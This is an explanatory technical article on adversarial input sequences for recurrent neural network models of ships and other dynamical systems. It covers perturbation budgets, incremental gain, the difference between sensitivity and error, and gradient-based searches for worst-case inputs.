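# Adversarial input sequences for recurrent neural network models of dynamical systems

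## What is a recurrent model of a physical system, and how can it be attacked?

A dynamical system, such as a ship, aircraft or engine, is one whose present state and inputs determine how its state changes over time. Engineers who want to control such a system, or to try out a manoeuvre before anyone performs it, need a model that predicts how the system will respond to a planned series of inputs. Many now train recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which carry a hidden state from one time step to the next, to make these predictions. An adversarial input sequence is a series of inputs altered, within some limit, to change the model's prediction as much as possible. The altered series might contain a slightly stronger gust, or a rudder movement a few seconds early. Searching for such a sequence shows how strongly a trained model can react to small changes in its inputs.

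Researchers at the University of Stuttgart have modelled the same patrol ship more than once. In *Robust Recurrent Neural Network to Identify Ship Motion in Open Water*, Frank, Aspandi and colleagues (2022) give their models six numbers for every second of sailing: the wind speed, the sine and cosine of the angle at which the wind meets the ship, the propeller speed, and the angles of the left and right rudder propellers. The models return five numbers: forward speed, sideways speed, the rates at which the ship rolls and turns, and the roll angle. The data cover 96 hours of simulated routine sailing. Waves also rock the simulated ship, but the inputs don't include them because a ship at sea has no practical way to measure them.

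In symbols, with $u_k$ for the inputs at step $k$, $x_k$ for the state and $y_k$ for the measured outputs, a dynamical system in discrete time is a pair of equations:

$$x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_k), \qquad y_k = G(x_k, u_k)$$

$F$ is the law of motion, and $G$ gives the sensor readings. One can derive both from physics, but measuring their constants is often expensive. Mohajerin and Waslander (2018), in *Multi-Step Prediction of Dynamic Systems with Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that measuring the drag of a quadrotor's blades requires a wind tunnel.

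System identification is the alternative: building the model from recorded inputs and outputs. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, divide the job into the data, a set of candidate models, a method for choosing among them, and validation of the winner. The usual method picks the parameters $\theta$ whose outputs $\hat y_k(\theta)$ lie closest to the recorded ones:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{k=1}^{N} \|y_k - \hat y_k(\theta)\|^2$$

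This sum covers only the situations in the recording. Schoukens and Ljung warn that a few points are enough to determine a linear model everywhere, whereas a nonlinear model can behave in any way outside the sampled region. A search for harmful inputs can leave that region unless it includes a constraint to stay inside.

### The hidden state

A simple RNN replaces the unknown $F$ and $G$ with

$$h_{k+1} = \tanh(W u_k + U h_k + b), \qquad \hat y_k = V h_k + d$$

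where $h_k$ is the hidden state, a list of perhaps a hundred numbers, and training sets the matrices $W$, $U$, $V$ and the vectors $b$, $d$. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Control-Oriented System Identification*, give a slightly more general version in their survey, with a nonlinear function on the output as well. Mohajerin and Waslander keep the output linear, since they want speeds and angles and not categories.

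The numbers in $h_k$ only have to summarise the past well enough to predict the future, and need not correspond to anything physical. This makes RNNs attractive when part of the true state is not measured. An ordinary feedforward network has to work from a fixed window of past measurements. Baier, Boukhers and Staab (2021) argue in *Hybrid Physics and Deep Learning Model for Interpretable Vehicle State Prediction* that, for the patrol ship, an RNN's hidden state can come to represent the waves, which no sensor measures.

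Simple RNNs are hard to train on long recordings. Training traces each error back through the time steps to the weights that caused it, and over hundreds of steps the signal fades away. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is an RNN that eases this problem with a second state, the cell state $c_k$, and three gates. In the form that Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, use, a single layer computes

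$$
\begin{aligned}
f_k &= \sigma(W_f u_k + U_f h_k + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
i_k &= \sigma(W_i u_k + U_i h_k + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
o_k &= \sigma(W_o u_k + U_o h_k + b_o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
\tilde c_k &= \tanh(W_c u_k + U_c h_k + b_c) && \text{(candidate)}\\
c_{k+1} &= f_k \odot c_k + i_k \odot \tilde c_k && \text{(cell state)}\\
h_{k+1} &= o_k \odot \tanh(c_{k+1}) && \text{(hidden state)}
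\end{aligned}
$$

and the output is $\hat y_k = V h_k + d$ as before. The function $\sigma$ returns values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so each gate works like a row of taps. The forget gate sets how much of each old cell entry survives the step. The input gate sets how much of the new candidate goes in. The output gate sets how much of the cell shows up in the hidden state, and through it in the prediction.

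The forget gate has the most influence on the effect of a disturbance. If its value is 0.5, less than one per cent of an old entry is left after seven steps. At 0.99, the entry takes 69 steps to fall by half, which for the ship is more than a minute. This long memory makes LSTMs useful, but Yoshihara and colleagues point out that it also means a brief abnormal input can remain in the state and spoil predictions after the input has returned to normal.

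In one of many variants, Mohajerin and Waslander let the gates read the cell state directly through peephole connections. On helicopter data, their LSTMs beat plainer recurrent networks that had more weights. Sivaranjani and colleagues describe transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, as a promising alternative.

### One step ahead, or hundreds

"Prediction" can refer to two different tasks. In one-step prediction, the model receives the measured outputs up to the present and estimates the next one. In multistep simulation, it receives the inputs and a starting state, then updates its own state without measurements to correct it. Schoukens and Ljung say simulation is much harder. When samples are taken fast enough, even a very simple linear model often predicts one step ahead well because little changes between samples, but the same model can fail completely in simulation.

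In *Online system identification in a Duffing oscillator by free energy minimisation* (2020), a small neural model of an oscillator with a nonlinear spring had a mean squared error of about 0.00006 one step ahead and 0.001 in simulation, some 17 times larger. *Least-Squares Multi-Step Koopman Operator Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports a more drastic case, though its models are not RNNs. They transform the state and then apply a fixed matrix at every step. With matrices fitted to single steps, an error could grow 2.5-fold at each step, so predictions diverged after 20 steps. Models fitted to many steps at once stayed stable for longer.

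The patrol-ship models run for 900 steps, or 15 minutes. Over that time, Baier and colleagues' LSTM had a typical position error of 290 metres on ordinary test data, with no attack, compared with 1,147 metres for a regression model. Mohajerin and Waslander's quadrotor models run for 190 steps, which cover only 1.9 seconds because a quadrotor moves much faster than a ship.

Training has to account for this. In "teacher forcing", the model receives the true previous state at every step, which makes training easier but differs from how the model is later used. Baier and colleagues, who combined an LSTM with physical equations, began with teacher forcing and then switched to feeding the model's own predictions back in. Most of their combined models did far worse without the first phase, and for one design they found no version that ran without diverging.

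Simulation is also where an altered input can do the most harm, because no new measurements arrive to correct the model's predictions. If a gust distorts the model's state in the second minute of a 15-minute simulation, the remaining predictions are computed from that distorted state without any outside correction.

### Where the hidden state starts

A model that runs on its own state needs a starting state. The ship's speed is known at the start, but the hundred hidden numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can look up the right values for them. Yoshihara and colleagues say that in practice people usually set them to zero. A common remedy is washout, which means starting from zero or random values and running the network over recorded data until their influence fades. Mohajerin and Waslander object that no one knows beforehand how long this takes, and that the predictions are unreliable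 in the meantime. One can also optimise the starting values as extra weights during training, but this provides no starting state for new data.

Their own solution is a second network, the initializer, which computes the starting state from a short stretch of past inputs and outputs. On the helicopter data it improved on washout, most clearly in the first steps, but over long runs the two methods had almost the same error. Frank and colleagues adopted the idea, using an LSTM that reads the 50 seconds of data before the prediction begins. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) describes the same problem in reservoir computers, a relative of the RNN, where a free run with too short a lead-in may start away from the states the real system moves through.

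The lead-in data are also an input, so an attacker who can falsify them can give the model a false starting state before its first prediction.

### What the models are for

Some of these models replace a slow simulation. *Learning Functionals via LSTM Neural Networks for Predicting Vessel Dynamics* (del Águila Ferrandis, Chryssostomidis and colleagues, 2020) trained LSTMs to predict a vessel's heave, pitch and roll from the height of the waves. The paper's fluid simulation of a battleship in a severe sea took several days on 300 processor cores, while the trained network makes a prediction in a fraction of a second.

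Other models are part of a controller. In model predictive control, the controller uses the model to find the series of future inputs that would give the best result, applies the first of them, and then repeats the calculation. Models are also used for forecasting. Mohajerin and Waslander mention a vehicle that loses its GPS signal and has to estimate its position until the signal returns. A bad prediction in a design study misleads an engineer, who may notice the error, while one in a control loop can lead directly to a rudder command at the next step.

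### Adversarial input sequences and their budgets

The term comes from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They attacked trained models by changing only their inputs. One target was an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. By changing about 9 words in reviews that averaged 71, they made it misclassify every review in its training set. For models that output sequences, they defined the attacker's problem as finding the smallest perturbation that brings the output within a set distance of a chosen target.

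For a physical system it is often more natural to turn this round, fix the size of the perturbation, and ask how far the output can move. Write $S$ for the trained model, which maps a whole input sequence $u$ to an output sequence, and $\vartheta$ for the perturbation. The task is then

$$\max_{\vartheta}\ \|S(u+\vartheta) - S(u)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\vartheta\| \le \varepsilon$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. (Frank and colleagues set no budget and maximise the ratio of output change to input change, known as a gain.) A budget means nothing until one says how to measure size. With $\vartheta_{k,m}$ for the change to input $m$ at step $k$, two common choices are the $\ell_2$ norm and the maximum norm:

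$$\|\vartheta\|_2 = \Big(\sum_{k,m} \vartheta_{k,m}^2\Big)^{1/2}, \qquad \|\vartheta\|_\infty = \max_{k,m} |\vartheta_{k,m}|$$

Both belong to one family, in which the sizes of the entries are raised to the power $p$ and added, and the $p$-th root of the sum is taken. As $p$ grows, the largest entry has more influence on the result, and in the limit the result is the size of that entry. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) uses this family to define stability.

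The choice of norm greatly affects what an attacker may do. Suppose the wind input is 1 metre per second too high for all 900 seconds. This perturbation has a maximum norm of 1 and an $\ell_2$ norm of 30. Adding a one-second gust of 30 metres per second instead also gives an $\ell_2$ norm of 30, so any $\ell_2$ budget that allows one of these perturbations allows the other. A maximum-norm budget of 1 allows the first but not the second. It also lets the attacker change every other input by up to 1 at every step, in whatever pattern does the most harm.

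The ship's inputs also include speeds and angles, which have different units, so adding their squares makes sense only after they are put on a common scale. Other studies measure the size of a change differently. Papernot and colleagues suggest counting the steps that the attacker changes, while Yoshihara and colleagues take the Euclidean length of the change at each step and then use the largest value over time. A budget of 0.1 in one study may therefore not be comparable to a budget of 0.1 in another.

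Attacks also differ in what the attacker has access to. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, so the attacker can calculate how a small change to any input at any step would affect the output. A black-box attack uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so the attacker has to try a sequence, look at the prediction, and try another. A model's developer can use either kind, but an intruder may be limited to black-box attacks.

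### Three meanings of "attack"

Adversarial inputs sometimes come from an actual attacker. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) studies neural networks that stand in for simulations of heat and coolant flow in a nuclear plant. In its scenario, an attacker falsifies sensor readings on their way to the network. The paper doesn't carry out a break-in but assumes that the attacker can already alter the readings, which it describes as consistent with known intrusions into industrial control systems. It then examines how the network's predictions change. Such an attack alters the data but not the plant, so nothing physical justifies the change in the prediction.

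Unlike an adversarial perturbation, a real gust moves the ship as well as the prediction. Some change in the output is then correct, and the model is wrong only if its prediction moves too far, too little or in the wrong direction. Nobody chooses the weather either, whereas a search can tune all 5,400 numbers in a perturbation (six inputs over 900 steps) against one particular model. An engineer can therefore infer very little from the existence of such a sequence about how often the sea will produce anything like it.

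In the simplest case, an attack can be a test that developers run on their own work. Frank and colleagues searched for the worst perturbations of models they had trained themselves. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, do something similar with neural networks that control a system instead of predicting it. During training, they search for violations of a robustness condition and use these counterexamples to improve the controller. Their method certified regions up to 78 times larger than those certified by a method based on linear matrix inequalities, which they derived for comparison. They still run a separate verifier after training, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

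## When does a large response count as an error?

Much of the research on adversarial inputs concerns tasks where a small change to the input should not change the output. An image classifier, for example, should still label a photograph of a cat correctly after a few pixels change, so any new label is an error. A model of a ship's motion should respond to a gust, because a real gust moves the ship. A large deviation therefore shows only that the model responds strongly to an input. Whether the response is an error depends on how the real ship would have responded to the same input.

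In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sort the existing definitions of a successful attack on a classifier into three groups. In their notation, $h$ is the classifier, $c$ gives the true label, $x$ is the original input and $x'$ is the perturbed input. The last column below gives the corresponding definition for a physical system.

| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Counterpart for a ship model |
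|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | $h(x') \neq h(x)$ | The prediction moves away from the model's own earlier prediction |
| Corrupted instance | $h(x') \neq c(x)$ | The prediction differs from the ship's motion under the original input |
| Error region | $h(x') \neq c(x')$ | The prediction differs from the ship's motion under the perturbed input |

All three definitions agree when the classifier labels the original input correctly and the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition "truth proximity". Small changes to photographs usually satisfy it, but changes to wind and rudder inputs generally don't, because they change how the ship moves.

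The definitions can then give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues show this for rules that return "yes" only if every bit on a certain list equals 1. If the list has ten bits, an attacker must flip about five bits on average to change the output, whether or not the rule is correct. Under the error-region definition, a correct rule never fails, however many bits the attacker flips. Diochnos and colleagues recommend this definition for general use.

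It is hard to tell whether a large response is an error without a correct output to compare it with, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that perturbed inputs usually have no labels. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) uses a reference classifier instead, and counts a perturbation as adversarial only if it changes the model's label but not the reference classifier's. The comparison is easier for physical systems, because a simulator built on the equations of motion can compute a reference output for inputs that nobody has recorded.

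### Finite gain and incremental gain

Control engineers describe the strength of a system's response by its gain. Frank and colleagues use two versions. A model $S$ has finite gain $\gamma$ if, for every input sequence $u$ of any length,

$$\|S(u)\|_2^2 \;\le\; \gamma^2\,\|u\|_2^2+\gamma_0$$

The constant $\gamma_0$ allows for output that comes from the starting state. Incremental gain compares two input sequences, $u^a$ and $u^b$, that begin from the same state:

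$$\|S(u^a)-S(u^b)\|_2 \;\le\; \gamma_{\text{inc}}\,\|u^a-u^b\|_2$$

The smallest $\gamma_{\text{inc}}$ that satisfies this is the Lipschitz constant of $S$, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change, each measured by its $\ell_2$ norm over the whole sequence. Frank and colleagues report squared gains, so a value of 20 in their results means the output can change by up to about 4.5 times as much as the input.

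A model can have a small finite gain and still be extremely sensitive to small changes in its input. Suppose its output is 0 for wind speeds below 10 and 1 for speeds of 10 or more. The output is never more than a tenth of the input, so the finite gain is 0.1. But wind speeds of 9.99 and 10 differ by only 0.01, while their outputs differ by 1, which is a ratio of 100. This ratio grows without limit as the lower speed approaches 10, so the incremental gain is infinite.

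Both ideas have roots in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (1966), where Zames looked for conditions under which a feedback system's outputs stay bounded and vary continuously with its inputs. Finite gain is a form of boundedness, and finite incremental gain is a strong form of continuity.

The relevant gain for an adversarial input sequence is the incremental gain, $\gamma_{\text{inc}}$. If the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm is at most $\varepsilon$, the prediction can change by at most $\gamma_{\text{inc}}\,\varepsilon$. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, estimate this gain for trained models by searching for the pair of inputs with the largest ratio of output change to input change. The estimate is a lower bound, because a better search might find a pair with a larger ratio.

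### Sensitivity and error

Incremental gain measures sensitivity: how far a prediction moves from the same model's earlier prediction. Error is the gap between the model and the real system, here $S^*$, when both receive the same perturbed input:

$$\text{sensitivity: } \|S(u+\vartheta)-S(u)\| \qquad\qquad \text{error: } \|S(u+\vartheta)-S^*(u+\vartheta)\|$$

Anyone who has the trained model can compute its sensitivity. Computing the error also requires the real system's response to an input that probably appears in no recording, so someone has to run a simulator or an experiment. Frank and colleagues' search for the incremental gain takes 1,000 steps per input sequence. If each step required a fluid simulation lasting several days, like the battleship simulation described earlier, a single search would take years. An experiment at sea is even harder because nobody can sail a ship through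 the same waves twice. A simulator can repeat the waves exactly, but it is also a model and leaves things out.

A cheaper procedure is to search with the learned model alone and then run the simulator once, on the input that the search found. Sometimes even a rough physical limit will do. By the triangle inequality,

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \|S(u+\vartheta)-S(u)\| \;-\; \|S^*(u+\vartheta)-S^*(u)\| \;-\; \|S(u)-S^*(u)\|$$

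The model's error on the perturbed input is at least the change in its prediction, minus the change in the real system's output, minus its error on the original input. Suppose adding a gust to the input changes the predicted roll angle by 20 degrees, the original prediction was wrong by 1 degree, and a naval architect can show that such a gust heels the ship by at most 5 degrees. The new prediction must then be wrong by at least 14 degrees.

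The patrol ship shows how a model could be accurate on its test data and still make an error of this kind. Frank and colleagues suspect that the ship's roll comes mostly from wind-driven waves. No input measures the waves, so a network has to learn how wind relates to waves. In routine data, strong wind and high waves presumably occur together. A ten-second gust pushes on the hull but is too short to raise high waves. A network that has learned to associate strong wind with high waves might predict heavy rolling anyway, and only a comparison with the simulator would show that the prediction was wrong.

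Published results sometimes mix the two measures. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* reports that attacks on four networks that predict pressure and flow in a heat exchanger raise error from about 1.5 per cent to between 37 and 63 per cent. The first figure is a true error, measured against simulations, but the figures under attack are sensitivities, because they compare each prediction with the same network's prediction for the unaltered input. In some of the attacks, the inlet velocity rises from about 4.5 to 4.8 metres per second while one or two other inputs also change. A real exchanger would respond to these changes too, but its flow seems unlikely to change by 20 per cent or more, as the predictions do. Many of these responses are therefore probably errors, though the score can't establish that. Random changes within the same bounds rarely moved the predictions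 that far, so the search did find unusually sensitive directions, but a real exchanger also has some of those.

The same paper proves a theorem that it presents as an impossibility result. As a network matches the true outputs and their rates of change more closely, its response to the worst perturbation approaches that of the physical system rather than zero. The paper concludes that accurate networks are inherently vulnerable. The error-region definition leads to the opposite conclusion, because such a network is reproducing the physical system's response and its error goes to zero.

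Some of the same researchers later measured the error itself in *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026). They trained a network on the viscous Burgers' equation, a standard test problem in fluid dynamics, and ran a numerical solver on both the original and the perturbed inputs. With ordinary training, the network's error rose from 3.27 per cent on clean inputs to 12.15 per cent under attack, so its predictions did get worse. They also argue that a small perturbation hardly changes the true solution in general, because the solution depends continuously on the input. But continuity alone doesn't limit how much the solution changes, and for some physical systems the change is large.

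### A fault that short tests miss

A system with a single state shows how sensitivity, error and the choice of test data interact. Let the true system and the learned model be

$$x_{k+1} = 0.9\,x_k + 0.1\,u_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat x_{k+1} = 0.99\,\hat x_k + 0.1\,u_k$$

Both start at zero and receive a constant input of 1.

| Steps | True system | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.297 |
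| 10 | 0.651 | 0.956 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 3.950 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 6.340 |
| Final value | 1 | 10 |

After three steps the model is about 10 per cent too high, a difference that sensor noise could hide. Setting $x_{k+1}=x_k$ gives the final values, which are $0.1/(1-0.9)=1$ for the true system and $0.1/(1-0.99)=10$ for the model. The learned coefficient is only a tenth too large, but the effect of past inputs decays ten times more slowly in the model, so a steady input keeps accumulating.

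A test set of short manoeuvres would miss this fault, and so would one in which the input keeps changing sign. If the input alternates between 1 and −1 at every step, the true output eventually swings by 0.053 either way and the model's by 0.050. A search for the incremental gain over long sequences would expose the fault by finding a sustained push, and would return a value close to 10, while the true system's gain is 1. The sequences have to be long because, over three steps, the ratio of output to input for a constant push is 0.20 for the true system and 0.21 for the model.

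Even a gain of 10 doesn't prove that the model is wrong, because that gain would have been correct if the true coefficient had been 0.99. To call it an error, we need to know something about the real system, if only that it settles near 1 under a steady push.

Frank and colleagues train the ship models on 50-second sequences and test them over 900 seconds. Errors that take minutes to build up therefore have little influence on training. The longer test can reveal them if the test data contain the sustained inputs that cause them.

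### Strong responses that are correct

A lightly damped structure, such as an aircraft wing or a tall mast, vibrates strongly when pushed at its natural frequency. For a simple oscillator with damping ratio $\zeta$, the vibration at resonance is about $1/(2\zeta)$ times the deflection under a constant force of the same strength, or about 50 times for a damping ratio of 0.01. The incremental gain of any stable linear system equals its largest amplification of any steady sine wave, called the H-infinity norm in control engineering. An accurate model of this oscillator must therefore have an incremental gain about 50 times its gain for a constant force. A model with twice the damping would have half the incremental gain and look more robust, but it would predict only half the vibration at resonance.

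Comparing the model's gain with the real structure's helps, but it isn't enough. Suppose the model has the right damping but a natural frequency 2 per cent too high. Its peak gain is exactly right, but at the structure's true resonance it predicts an amplification of 23 instead of 50, and the predicted vibration is out of step with the real one. An attack based only on sensitivity would drive the model at its own, wrong frequency and report a gain of 50, which an engineer would accept as correct.

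Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, test several kinds of model on vibration data from a ground test of an F-16 aircraft, which has strong resonances. They plot each model's test error against its sensitivity. A type of RNN with built-in limits on its gain achieves a better trade-off between the two than an LSTM or a simple RNN. Since a less sensitive model could also reproduce the data, this suggests that much of the LSTM's extra sensitivity did not come from the aircraft's resonances. The plot can't show whether this also holds at frequencies that the ground test didn't excite.

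### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially until they are as large as the motion. If a difference of one millionth doubles at every step, it exceeds 1 after 20 steps. A perfect copy of the system's equations would therefore have a very large incremental gain over a long sequence. It would also show a large error unless its starting state matched the real one exactly. No measurement can ensure such a match.

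A system with bounded outputs can still be sensitive to small changes. Manchester and colleagues give the example of a double pendulum, whose motion stays within limits but is chaotic for large initial swings. They note that the same can happen in RNNs, where functions such as tanh keep the hidden state in a fixed range but nearby states can still move apart rapidly within it.

Most weather models are not RNNs, but they too make long forecasts by feeding their own output back in. In physics-based weather models, tiny perturbations grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, and smaller ones grow faster. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, compared this growth with that in Pangu-Weather, an AI model that has versions with different time steps. In the 24-hour version, small perturbations grew slowly, yet forecasts remained useful for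 9.3 days. In the one-hour version, their growth was much closer to that in physics-based models, but forecasts remained useful for only 2 days. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that GenCast, a probabilistic AI model, also appears to underestimate the growth at the largest and smallest scales.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the effect to training data that omit small, fast processes. They tested this on a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on widely spaced samples of the slow variables were still chaotic, but nearby states separated about eight times more slowly than in the true system. These networks also forecast the slow variables about seven times more accurately than networks trained on everything. For such systems, a model can be more useful because it is less sensitive than the real system. Comparing how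 fast small differences grow, or comparing only the first few steps, is more informative than checking whether two long trajectories agree.

### Inputs in different units

Changing the wind input from metres per second to kilometres per hour makes every wind value 3.6 times larger and so divides the model's gain with respect to wind by 3.6, even though the model itself is unchanged. With several inputs, rescaling also changes which perturbation is worst, because a search concentrates a perturbation of limited size on the inputs where each unit has the most effect. The choice of output units matters too. In a plain sum of squares, a change of 0.3 metres per second in the ship's speed counts as much as a change of 0.3 radians (17 degrees) in its roll angle.

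The usual remedy is to standardise each input by subtracting its mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, one standardised unit is 0.26 metres per second of inlet velocity, 17 kelvin of inlet temperature or 6,303 watts per square metre of heat flux. This makes the inputs comparable, but the physical size of a unit then depends on the training data. If the training data for a ship came from a calm month, the standard deviation of wind speed would be small, and the same budget would allow much weaker gusts than if the data had included storms.

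A gain therefore means little without its scaling, and it is safer to compare gains under the same scaling. In the example with coefficients 0.9 and 0.99, a change of units would multiply both gains by the same factor, so the model's gain would still be ten times too large.

### Models that respond too little

If we exchange the two coefficients, the true system has 0.99 and the learned model has 0.9. The model's gain is now 1, so it would count as very robust under a gain test. Under a steady input, the model settles at 1 while the true system rises to 10. The error is as large as before, but a search for large movements in the model's output won't find it. A model that always predicts zero is the extreme case, with a gain of zero.

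In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this failure in image classifiers. They turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and classifiers that were too insensitive to changes still labelled it a 3. They also attacked a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct label on 87 per cent of test images if each pixel's brightness changed by no more than 0.4. Within that limit, they altered images so that people read a different digit. The classifier's label matched people's reading on 60 per cent of the images altered by an algorithm and only 12 per cent of those altered by hand. The guarantee held, but it covered changes that should have altered the classifier's label.

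Limiting the gain of a ship model may similarly make it less accurate. Frank and colleagues' gain-limited RNNs had a typical roll-angle error of about 1 degree on ordinary test data, compared with 0.4 degrees for one of their unconstrained models. The researchers speculate that the limits kept the networks from learning how wind leads to waves and waves to roll.

To catch a model that responds too little, an engineer has to start from the real system. The engineer can search the simulator for inputs that move the simulated ship strongly, such as a rudder rhythm that builds up its roll, and then check that the learned model also predicts strong motion.

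## How do gradients find a damaging input sequence?

A perturbation for the patrol-ship model consists of 5,400 numbers, far too many to try every combination. Gradients make the search manageable by giving, for each number, the rate at which the prediction would change if that number rose slightly. An attacker uses the same calculation as training, but changes the inputs and keeps the weights fixed.

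The search goes as follows:

1. Take the trained model and leave its weights alone.
2. Choose an objective $J$, a single number that measures the damage. A common choice is the squared distance between the new prediction and the original one.
3. Begin with a small random perturbation $\vartheta$.
4. Run the model over the whole perturbed sequence and store the hidden state at every step.
5. Work backwards from the last step to the first to find the derivative of $J$ with respect to every input at every step.
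6. Change $\vartheta$ slightly in a direction that increases $J$.
7. If $\vartheta$ now exceeds the budget, move it back to the nearest perturbation within the budget.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 many times and keep the best perturbation.

The random start matters because a search that began with no perturbation would never move. The squared distance there is zero, its lowest possible value, so all its derivatives are zero as well.

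### Carrying the derivative back through time

In a simple RNN, the input $u_k$ affects the next hidden state $h_{k+1}$, which affects the one after it, and so on to the end of the sequence. Two matrices of derivatives, or Jacobians, describe what happens at each step:

$$A_k = \frac{\partial h_{k+1}}{\partial h_k} = D_k U, \qquad B_k = \frac{\partial h_{k+1}}{\partial u_k} = D_k W$$

Here $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of the tanh functions at step $k$. By the chain rule, the effect of the input at step $k$ on the output at a later step $j$ is a product of Jacobians:

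$$\frac{\partial \hat y_j}{\partial u_k} = V A_{j-1} A_{j-2} \cdots A_{k+1} B_k$$

The attack doesn't have to compute each of these products separately. Let $\lambda_k$ be the derivative of $J$ with respect to $h_k$, counting every output that $h_k$ influences. If the sequence ends at step $N$, the calculation starts with $\lambda_N = V^\top\, \partial J/\partial \hat y_N$ and works backwards:

$$\lambda_k = V^\top \frac{\partial J}{\partial \hat y_k} + A_k^\top \lambda_{k+1}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial u_k} = B_k^\top \lambda_{k+1}$$

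Backpropagation through time computes all 5,400 derivatives in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the model. Estimating them by changing one input at a time would take 5,400 runs.

The long product of Jacobians is also the main source of trouble, because it can shrink or grow exponentially with the number of factors. If every factor were the number 0.9, a product of 100 factors would be about 0.00003, and if every factor were 1.1, about 13,800. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio analyse both cases for training in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012). The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so if the matrix $U$ shrinks every vector, the product must shrink exponentially. If $U$ stretches some vectors, the product can explode, but it doesn't have to.

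A gradient may vanish because the input no longer affects the prediction. If the model's state retains nothing of a gust from ten minutes ago, altering that gust won't change the present prediction, and the search can ignore it. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it can also be near zero when a larger change would matter. When the input to a tanh function is 5, for example, the slope is about 0.0002, and a small change barely affects the output. A larger change could move the input back towards zero, where the function is steep and the output responds strongly.

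Exploding gradients are partly useful to an attacker, because a huge gradient shows that the model is very sensitive to some small change. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the same Jacobians govern how a disturbance spreads forwards and how the gradient travels backwards. *Gradient Flossing* (2023) makes this link through Lyapunov exponents, the average exponential growth rates of tiny differences. A positive exponent means that some small disturbances grow and that the gradient explodes along with them.

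The gradient is a poor guide to how large a step to take. With a growth factor of 13,800, it implies that a disturbance of 0.001 will grow to 13.8, which is impossible for a hidden state that stays between −1 and 1. Pascanu and colleagues found that exploding gradients go with steep walls in the error surface, where a full-sized step can send the search far off course. Their remedy is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length but keeps its direction. According to *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021), gradients inevitably diverge if the hidden state settles into chaotic motion, but an attacker can still search over shorter stretches of the sequence.

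### An example with 50 steps

The true system from the earlier example of a fault that short tests miss,

$$x_{k+1} = 0.9\,x_k + 0.1\,u_k,$$

is simple enough to work out the worst perturbation exactly. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most 0.05 over 50 steps and wants to move the last output, $x_{50}$, as far as possible. All the Jacobians are constant, so the derivative with respect to the input at step $k$ is

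$$\frac{\partial x_{50}}{\partial u_k} = 0.1 \times 0.9^{49-k}$$

Every derivative is positive, so the attacker should raise every input by the full 0.05. The output then rises by $0.05 \times (1 - 0.9^{50}) = 0.0497$.

If the attacker chooses each sign by tossing a coin, most of the pushes cancel out and the output typically moves by about 0.0115. The output moves the most when all 50 signs agree, which happens by chance about once in 560 trillion attempts. The last 22 steps account for about 90 per cent of the effect, but getting just those signs to agree still takes about two million attempts on average.

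Now replace 0.9 with −0.9. The state changes sign at every step, and so do the derivatives. The worst perturbation must alternate too.

| Perturbation, 0.05 at each step | Output change with 0.9 | Output change with −0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant push | 0.0497 | 0.0026 |
| Alternating push | 0.0026 | 0.0497 |
| Random signs (typical) | 0.0115 | 0.0115 |

The two systems are equally sensitive, but to different patterns. Someone who tested the second system only with steady pushes would conclude that it barely reacts. Because sensitivity depends on the pattern, the worst inputs often follow the system's own oscillation. If a model ship rolls with a period of ten seconds, the effect of a brief push on a later roll angle changes sign every five seconds, so the worst perturbation tends to reverse direction at the same interval. The attacker doesn't need to know the period, because the derivatives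 already reflect it.

Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, found that gradients had a similar advantage over random noise in a simulated controller for an electric motor. They added small perturbations to the motor's measurements to mislead an eavesdropper trying to learn a model of the system. Perturbations computed from gradients caused larger prediction errors than random ones of the same average size, and the difference grew as the perturbations got larger.

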